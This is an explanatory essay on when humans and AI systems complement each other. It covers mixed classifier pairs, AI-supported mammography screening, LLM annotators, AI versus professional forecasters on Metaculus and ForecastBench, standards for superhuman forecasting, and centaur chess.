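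### When a mixed pair beats two people or two machines

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) shows when it is better to pair a person with a machine than with another person. In its model, each classifier, human or machine, gives every possible label a hidden score. Let h be the gap between a person's average scores for the right label and a wrong one, measured in standard deviations, and let m be the same gap for a machine. A larger gap means a more accurate classifier.

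The accuracy of a pair also depends on how strongly the two members' scores are correlated. Let r be the correlation between a person and a machine, r_H between two people, and r_M between two machines. If someone combines the scores in the best possible way, the squared gap for each pair is

two people: 2h² / (1 + r_H)

two machines: 2m² / (1 + r_M)

one of each: (h² + m² − 2rhm) / (1 − r²)

The pair with the largest value is the most accurate. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.62 between people, 0.71 between machines and 0.33 between a person and a machine, close to those they found in an experiment.

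Suppose there are two labels and a person who is right 75% of the time. With those correlations, the formulas imply that a person paired with a machine does better than two people or two machines if the machine alone is right between about 70% and 83% of the time. Two people do best if the machine is less accurate than that, and two machines do best if it is more accurate. Even if the person's and machine's scores were uncorrelated, the range would only widen to about 63% to 95%.

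In the experiment, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted 1,200 photographs, shown at four levels of distortion, into 16 categories. As the theory predicts, pairing a person with a network beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks only when the people and networks had similar accuracy.

Confidence ratings made a large difference, because two voters who disagree have no other way to break the tie. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 64% of the time when the researchers used only the two members' labels, and 72% when they also used both members' confidence.

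### Combining answers is different from giving advice

In this theory, a pair is never worse than its better member, because the best combination can ignore the weaker one. People who see an AI's answer before deciding often fail to do this.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed the results in standard deviations of performance to pool them across different tasks.

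| Comparison | Average difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, where the human alone was better | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People usually performed better with AI help than without it, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another experiment with the same design but photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

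The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The baseline is also slightly too high, because it uses the higher of the human and AI scores in each experiment, and some of those scores were higher by luck. A 2026 reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told people whether their answers had been correct. Most studies gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable.

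The meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether an AI's separate answer could improve a group's answer, because in more than 95% of its systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. These two ways of using an AI can give very different results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of what it could have contributed did not reach the physicians' final answers.

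*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares showing people an AI's answer with combining answers that people and the AI give separately. In the combined procedure, a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's answer.

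The researchers traced the advantage to cases where the AI disagreed with the first person:

| When the AI disagreed and was | Share of all cases | People given advice chose correctly | The tiebreaker chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People mostly kept their original answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Using a tiebreaker instead gained about 8 points from the cases in the first row and lost about 4 from those in the second. The net gain depends on the AI being right more often than wrong when it disagrees. The tiebreaker also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the improvement may come from the extra human opinion.

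Shared errors weaken a majority vote, but advice from the same AI doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In the cancer diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help while making their diagnoses were more accurate, shared fewer errors and gained more from majority voting than those who had no AI help.

### What a screening trial measures

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

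Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The difference of 6.7 percentage points is the effect of the whole workflow, including the number of readings, the marks on the scans and the radiologists' reactions to the AI. It isn't the effect of adding an AI's opinion to two fixed human opinions, because nobody recorded what two unaided radiologists would have said about the scans in the AI group. A health service choosing between the two systems needs the effect of the workflow. It would also want to know the effect on workload, which a comparison of accuracy would miss. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading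 work by 44%.

Radiologists change their opinions when they see an AI's answer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They also raised far fewer false alarms, with specificity rising from 67% to 86%. Cancer is much rarer in real screening, so these figures may not apply there, but they show why we can't assume that people who use an AI will keep all their own findings and gain the AI's as well.

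To measure what an AI adds to radiologists' opinions, researchers have to hide its answers from them at first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

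The Swedish trial's measure of truth also needs careful interpretation. It counts both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together with the detection percentages, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

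AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers, but the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is weaker evidence of how many dangerous cancers standard screening misses.

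### The alternative annotator test

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text and images or to grade other models' answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators when nobody knows the correct labels. The test works as follows:

1. Have at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
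2. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. Calculate the percentage of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person does, and the percentage on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's percentage is higher than the person's minus a margin. The margin allows for the model being cheaper, and the researchers suggest 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers.
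5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some style of prompt. With margins below 5 points, the models the researchers examined failed on all but one dataset, while with margins above 30 points they passed on almost all of them. A pass therefore means that a model is close enough to a human annotator for the savings to justify using it, not necessarily that it is better.

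A larger problem is that a model can fail the test because it is right. Suppose three experts label 100 scans and always agree, but are wrong on 20 of them. The table compares three invented models, using the margin for experts.

| Model | Correct labels | Items on which it does at least as well as an expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts | 80 | 100% | Pass |
| Copies them but adds 10 mistakes | 70 | 90% | Pass |
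| Always right | 100 | 80% | Fail |

Each expert agrees perfectly with the other two, so a model has to exceed 80% to pass. The perfect model loses on the 20 scans where it could have corrected the experts. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model can get the highest possible score by always giving the annotators' majority label. Such a model is therefore the ideal annotator by this test, although it adds nothing to the majority.

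The test works much better when annotators make independent mistakes. If each expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no labels, independently of the others, two experts agree on 68% of items. A perfect model agrees with each expert on 80%, so it would score higher than all of them. Agreement fails as a measure of accuracy when annotators make the same mistakes.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, has the same limitation. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's label and checks whether the three labels still agree about as well as before. With the best prompt for each model, models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When people barely agree with one another, even a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is clearly better than chance.

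The test was also checked against known answers on one set of photographs, where people were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but annotators who are right so often share few mistakes for a better model to correct.

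### Finding a model that is right when the crowd is wrong

Researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the crowd's own answers to find such a model. Later outcomes are the most convincing evidence. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. The AI gave its highest risk score to 40% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed, but to about 9% of the mammograms from women without cancer. When the researchers set the AI to raise as many false alarms as the first radiologist, it detected 68.3% of cancers and the radiologist detected 68.6%. An AI can therefore be about as accurate as a radiologist and still recognise cancers that the existing system misses.

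A better test can sometimes provide the answer sooner. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women whose mammograms had been read as clear but whom an AI had rated as high risk. Those who had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". The AI had evidently flagged women with cancers that the radiologists had missed. To measure how well it chose them, researchers would also need to give MRI scans to some women it hadn't flagged.

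Where no outcome or better test exists, experts can review the answers without knowing which came from the model. They need more time or information than the original crowd had, or they may repeat its mistakes. They should also review some cases on which the model and the crowd agreed, because if they review only disagreements, they will miss errors that the model and the crowd both made.

Researchers can also mix in items with known answers, provided the model hasn't seen them in training. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for such items, which scores the model and each person against the correct answers and sets the margin to zero. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats their average of 60 but outscores only one of them.

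Beating most individuals is easier than beating their majority vote. If three people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A model that is right 85% of the time would therefore be more accurate than each person but less accurate than their vote.

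## Have AI forecasters overtaken the best human forecasters?

In their most recent contest, a team of AI bots and a team of professional forecasters were almost equally accurate. Metaculus runs these contests with ten forecasters it calls Pros, whom it picks for their track records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on December 1 that the Pros beat the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

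The points are head-to-head scores, and a negative number means that the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1.0) |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) |
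| Summer 2026 | −0.26 (about −6.6 to 6.1, inferred from the p-value) |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability of 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it 59.3%.

In early 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered the contest's 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered a random 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other questions and combined the forecasts of the top ten into a team forecast, so luck on the 99 questions used for the comparison didn't affect which bots it chose. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

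The improvement since mid-2025 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A shift toward easier question types explains little of it. The bots did worst in 2025 on multiple-choice questions, which were less common in 2026, but they would still have scored about −18.7 in 2025 with the 2026 mix of question types. The Pros' performance can also change, and Metaculus suggested in 2025 that they had improved by practising as a team.

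### Individuals and teams

The bots look worse when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In the summer, four Pros finished ahead of every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

But the Pros' individual forecasts were partly a team effort. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while each bot worked alone. A Pro who moved towards the average of this strong group would usually have improved her score, so the fact that nine Pros beat every bot is much weaker evidence than nine independent wins would be.

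The ranking also depends on Metaculus's use of total points, which penalises forecasters for missing questions. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered only 71 of the 99 questions, came 15th, but its average of 23.2 points was higher than that of six Pros. If Metaculus had ranked forecasters by average, at most four Pros would have finished ahead of every bot. However, the interval around Preseen-Chestnut's average ran from 11 to 35 points, and Metaculus uses totals because a few lucky questions can produce a high average.

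Small teams of bots did better than the best bot alone. Against the Pros' combined forecast, the best bot scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring 2026, the best bot lost to nearly every Pro, but the best team of bots was statistically indistinguishable from the Pros' team. The team comparison is the better guide for anyone who can get a combined forecast from either bots or Pros.

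The Pros did better than the bot team on 64% of the spring questions. If each question had been a coin toss, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. But a forecaster can win most questions and still be worse. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, someone who says 95% will beat someone who says 90% nine times out of ten, but her expected log score is lower because she loses so much on the rare misses. Metaculus reports that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins, which is why the averages were so close.

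Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament that ranks individuals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20 a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots.) This is impressive, but the bots may have used the crowd's forecast, which Metaculus reveals partway through many tournament questions. Laertes was also on the spring bot team, yet it finished outside the top 20 on the questions it shared with the Pros. It may have improved since then or missed some of those questions, but individual rankings are also very noisy.

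In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) is more confident. He cites the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It is plausible that they equal the best humans, but the evidence that they beat them is thin. Alexander also says they are weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind the top superforecasters.

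### How many questions would settle it?

Suppose the Pros really are 1.25 points better than the bots. How many questions would Metaculus need to detect this? The spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which implies a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. The usual formula is then

questions needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 18.1 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,300

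The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists). At 99 questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, collecting enough questions would take more than four years, and the bots would be completely different by then.

With only 99 questions, a test would detect a real gap of 1.25 points about 17% of the time. Metaculus would probably have found no significant difference even if the Pros were that much better, and it rightly warns readers not to treat the result as a tie.

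The intervals are more informative than the failed tests. The spring interval makes a human lead of more than 5 points unlikely, which was not true in any earlier season. If someone had decided in advance that a gap of up to 5 points either way was too small to matter, the spring result would count as evidence of equality, but it would not if they had chosen a margin of 2 points. Metaculus would need about 700 questions to show that the gap is within 2 points, even if the two teams were exactly equal.

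The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its interval is almost twice as wide.

### The ForecastBench claim

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI models had "likely" matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from Cassi, had a p-value of 0.41 in a one-sided test that assumed it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

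The institute described all of these systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This is a weak standard, and it is easiest to meet when the data are noisy. A system with a p-value of 0.14 could well be worse than the superforecasters.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, as did an anonymous entry. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment than its dataset questions because they often concern one-off events. On the dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard based on early results. Their success there isn't surprising, because models can look up past data and calculate how often something has happened.

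The institute acknowledged that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment linking them to later questions grows less reliable with time. It also acknowledged that the rankings could change as more questions resolve. Because many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, it considered the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

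If people can get the superforecasters' combined forecast, it is the right standard for deciding whether to use an AI instead. A reader responding to Bastani and colleagues objected that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. That objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models and has another model review their reasoning.

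Cassi, whose system the institute later ranked closest to the superforecasters, entered a bot in Metaculus's spring tournament. On 97 of the questions the Pros answered, the bot averaged 17.4 points. Each of the ten Pros averaged more, between 18.6 and 25.3. The interval around the bot's average ran from 9.7 to 25.2, so the bot may have been as good as most of the Pros. Cassi may also have entered a different version on ForecastBench.

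### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute. It mainly objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single human round from July 2024. This is a serious problem, because the human result comes from few questions and nobody has tested whether it still holds. But the error could favor either side. On market questions, the comparison assumes that superforecasters would have kept their 2024 lead over market prices. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders now use AI, this assumption overstates how well superforecasters would do now.

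Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, since its research found that teams outperform individuals. "Largely alone" seems too strong because the round ended in group work, but the nine-day limit probably left less time for discussion than Good Judgment's forecasters normally have.

Another fair criticism is that the superforecasters on ForecastBench had little opportunity to update their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's clients receive forecasts that people revise as news arrives. The benchmark is therefore limited evidence about a live forecasting service. But updating wouldn't necessarily put people ahead, because an AI system can revise its forecasts every hour at little cost.

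The company's objection that some market questions are really dataset questions is less convincing. One of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A climate database will eventually settle that question, but databases also record election results, which doesn't make elections easy to predict. A better objection would be that past data almost determine the right forecast for some of these questions.

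Good Judgment also argues that the benchmark hasn't dealt with copying. The parity claim does leave open whether the leading systems improve on the market price, and Dominus found no entry that clearly did. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's report that Pros led AI "by a large margin" in all of its quarterly contests. That was true of most of the contests up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer 2026 results have made it out of date.

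### The Federal Reserve test

Good Judgment's most interesting evidence is a *Financial Times* comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The newspaper ran the AI on past decisions from November 2024 onwards and tried to keep it from using later information. It found that the AI did about as well as the market but no better, and concluded that the AI "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

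Leaked outcomes would have helped the AI, so they can't explain why it failed to beat the market. But the sample is very small. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the test probably covered about 14, and most of them were fairly predictable by the time they came.

According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found them 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. That is better evidence than any single decision, but it covers at most 16.

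The company's favourite example is from September 2025, when Superforecasters put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast fell below 90% before catching up. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.006. Raising a forecast to 100% improves the score only slightly if the event happens and can worsen it a great deal if it doesn't.

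Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when markets overreacted and superforecasters barely changed their forecasts. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices could not have stayed as steady. That is probably true of a system that follows the market closely, but not all AI systems have to. The Bridgewater forecaster's predictions, for example, often differed widely from the market's.

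Superforecasters also did well in a more recent live test. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the betting market across 16 races, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. One correct judgment about the national mood could explain much of the lead, because superforecasters gave the Democrats a better chance than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all four. No AI took part, so the result shows only that superforecasters may still be ahead of some markets.

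### What the bots would add to the Pros

None of these contests measures what the AI would add to the human team, which depends on how much their mistakes overlap. This matters for Good Judgment's position, because its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends using superforecasters and AI together.

Metaculus could measure the bots' contribution with scores it has already calculated. Let s be the bot team's head-to-head score on one question. If we average the two teams' probabilities, the head-to-head score of this blend against the Pros is

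100 × ln((1 + e^(s/100)) / 2)

Suppose the bots score +40 against the Pros on one question and −40 on another. They tie with the Pros overall, but an equal-weight blend of the bot and Pro forecasts scores +22 and −18, so it beats the Pros by an average of 2 points per question. The blend's average score against the Pros over all the shared questions, with a confidence interval, would show whether the blend improves on the Pros alone.

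We can estimate the average from the published results. For scores of moderate size, it is close to half the average of s, plus 1/800 of the average of s². The average of s² depends on the standard deviation, which we can infer from the confidence interval and the number of questions. For the summer, we assume about 100 shared questions, as in earlier seasons.

| Season | Bots against the Pros | Blend against the Pros (estimate) |
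|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −7 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −0.2 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | +1 |

In 2025, giving the bots half the weight would have made the Pros' forecast much worse. In spring 2026 it would have made almost no difference, and in the summer it may have helped slightly. The margins of error are roughly 2 points for the spring and 3 for the summer, so neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Detecting a true gain of 1 point would take about 500 questions if scores varied as much as in the spring, and more if they varied as much as in the summer.

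The bots' forecasts should perhaps get some weight, but less than half. An encompassing regression could estimate how much, as Alur and colleagues did when they combined their system with market prices. But the spring contest had only 63 yes-or-no questions, and with so few, even a useless forecast would appear to add about 0.8 points. Setting the weight using earlier seasons and testing it on a new one would be safer.

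Metaculus should also check whether the Pros' median is too cautious and, if so, correct it before adding the bots. It could then remove each Pro in turn to measure how much one more person adds, and run the main test in reverse to measure what the Pros add to the bots. Metaculus noted in 2025 that the Pros had access to better AI tools for research, so the results would show what bots add to people who may already use AI.

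ForecastBench's published data can't be used to measure what Cassi's system would add to the superforecasters' forecasts, because the two answered questions from different years. Vaticinus Research measured what models and superforecasters each added to the market price, not what a model would add to the superforecasters. The institute could fill this gap with its new round if it publishes forecasts from both models and superforecasters on the same questions and dates.

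## What would count as evidence of superhuman judgment?

By the summer of 2026, the best team of AI forecasters was about as accurate as a team of professionals. If the AI forecasters keep improving, many people will call them superhuman. That could mean a system is better than most people, better than any one person, or so good that adding people's forecasts to its own no longer improves accuracy.

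### Six possible standards

| The model | Why this might count as superhuman | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Beats a typical person | Most people never consult anyone better | Many people can do it too |
| Beats the best individual | This is the usual meaning in chess | A plain average of people's answers can sometimes do it |
| Beats a team of experts | A team can share research and correct mistakes | The result depends on who is in the team and how long they have |
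| Beats the best aggregate | No known way of combining people's forecasts does better | The crowd may be weak, or may have older news |
| Improves the best aggregate | The model has something the crowd lacks | So may an ordinary new member of the crowd |
| Encompasses the best aggregate | People's forecasts no longer help | One person with private information can prevent it |

The standards that involve beating someone get roughly harder as you go down the table. Encompassing is harder still. It requires that the best blend of the model and the crowd give the crowd no weight, which can happen only if the model is at least as accurate as the crowd. Improving the aggregate doesn't fit this order, because even a model that is less accurate than a typical person can do it.

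In September 2024, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* proposed the fourth standard, that a superhuman forecaster should consistently beat the crowd on many randomly selected questions from a good forecasting site. FutureSearch also considered requiring an AI to beat every possible combination of people, but thought this too hard to measure. The company sells AI forecasting, and acknowledged that much of its work would be obsolete if simple systems succeeded easily.

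One reader objected that the crowd standard is unfairly high because the crowd is better than nearly all individuals. FutureSearch replied that a few people forecast about as well as the crowd. The crowd standard seems better for deciding whether to replace people, since a spreadsheet that averages survey answers could count as a superhuman forecaster if it only had to beat individuals.

### Beating a crowd without improving it

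In the invented four-question example, Model A improved the crowd's forecast without beating the crowd. A model can also beat the crowd without improving its forecast if the forecasts are combined by median, but not if they are averaged. Suppose three people and a model forecast two events, and both happen.

| | People's forecasts | People's median | Model | Median with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
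| Event 1 | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Event 2 | 20%, 80%, 90% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.111 |

The model beats the crowd, with a score less than half as large, yet adding its forecasts makes the crowd worse. The median doesn't change on the first event, where the model's forecast is better, but moves towards the model's forecast on the second, where it is worse. Beating a crowd therefore doesn't guarantee improving it, or vice versa, unless we also specify how the forecasts are combined.

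### When people stop helping

Reverse encompassing tests whether people still add anything to the model. Suppose a crowd has a Brier score of 0.090, a model has 0.078, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The model clearly beats the crowd, but the best blend gives the crowd about a third of the weight and scores 0.074, so dropping the people would reduce accuracy. With these scores, the best blend would give the crowd no positive weight only if the correlation were about 0.93 or higher.

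To test this, researchers can use the encompassing regression to check whether the crowd's forecast improves predictions once the model's is included. As with claims of equal accuracy, they have to show that any human contribution is below a margin set in advance, not just that it is statistically insignificant.

To test a model for superhuman judgment, evaluators have to hide the crowd's forecast from it. Otherwise a model that made good use of a market price would pass the test while relying on the traders' judgment.

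### How human help lost its value in chess

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. For years afterwards, people could still improve on how chess programs played alone. The best evidence comes from freestyle tournaments, in which teams could use any combination of people and computers.

ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament in June 2005. They finished ahead of the powerful Hydra machines and beat a grandmaster's team in the final. Their opponents had engines too, so the amateurs' advantage probably came from using engines well. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed the one remaining engine playing without human help in the same event.

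The human advantage was smaller than these victories suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to analyse 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and a similar number by engines alone. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's preferred moves, but engines alone made slightly smaller errors.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any engine. Human research could still win games against engine users in 2017. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game from that year in which Edwards prepared a move that engines had missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece. But an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament the same year, and the best team with a human came third.

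Edwards won the 32nd correspondence chess world championship in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. One win followed an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator, 2022) leaves out these unusual games and counts only one decisive result in the other 120. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the next final, which ended in August 2025, and all ten wins resulted from a player's death.

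Together with the 2017 tournament, these draws are good evidence that human help with choosing moves is now worth very little. They don't prove that people contribute nothing, because a small human improvement won't change the result if good play by both sides leads to a draw, and because no engine competed alone in these finals. People may still help in other ways, such as organising several engines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, suggests that human contributions can move from one level of the work to another.

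In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) tested how the gap in strength between two chess players affects their team. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program picked which move to play. With a draw counted as half a win, Maia alone scored 40% against a standard engine and Leela alone scored 35%. The team scored up to 54% when the third program had learned which player to trust in which positions.

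The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. The team still gained with the first of these, but in the two teams whose players were more unequal, neither type of selector they tried could make Maia useful. An "oracle", which could simulate the opponent's replies before choosing, did improve these two teams. Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as a sign of untapped potential, but the improvement may be mostly hindsight. If someone chooses the better of two forecasts after each event, even a forecaster who guesses at random will seem to help.

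### The claim of superhuman forecasting in 2024

On September 8, 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues built it by combining GPT-4o with news searches and a detailed prompt, as described in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024). On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the bot was 87.7% accurate and the Metaculus crowd 87.0%. The researchers argued that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman too.

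The announcement didn't define accuracy or explain how the researchers chose the questions. If accuracy means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the bot's lead was about one question. That measure would also treat forecasts of 51% and 99% as equally good.

Critics mainly worried that the bot might have seen leaked outcomes, because it answered the questions after the events. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader searched for "Israel attack on Iran" among pages dated before October 2023. The top result was dated 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code checked some pages for update dates, but doubted that this caught every leak.

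Danny Halawi, who had developed a rival system, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and someone who answers 50% to every question. This was only one retest, but the gap was far larger than the bot's original lead.

FutureSearch added that the bot had beaten the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its probabilities. It asked whether the bot would still have won if the human forecasts had received the same adjustment. Adjusting both is the right comparison, since better calibration alone could explain such a small lead.

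Other claims from 2024 also relied on loose standards. According to FutureSearch, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* treated two sets of forecasts as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19 on the paper's 31 questions, so answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, would have counted as equivalent to the crowd.

Metaculus replied in *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* that AI did not yet match experienced forecasters, and it set up live contests to test this. The bots were clearly behind the professionals in the first half of 2025 and roughly level with them in 2026. The 2024 claim was therefore premature, and its evidence was too weak to show even that the bot equalled the crowd.

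### How many people is a model worth?

A Brier score means little to most readers, so we could instead ask how many people's forecasts we would have to average to match the model. If each person in a pool scores 0.20 and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.6, the formula for equally accurate forecasters gives the average of n people's forecasts a score of 0.12 + 0.08/n.

| Forecast | Brier score |
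|---|---|
| One person | 0.200 |
| Average of 4 people | 0.140 |
| Average of 16 people | 0.125 |
| Average of a very large crowd | 0.120 |

A model that scores 0.140 is worth four people from this pool, and one that scores 0.125 is worth 16. If a model scores below 0.120, no number of these people can match it. Near that limit, a small change in the score changes the estimate a lot. If the second model's true score were 0.121, it would be worth 80 people, and if it were 0.129, it would be worth about nine.

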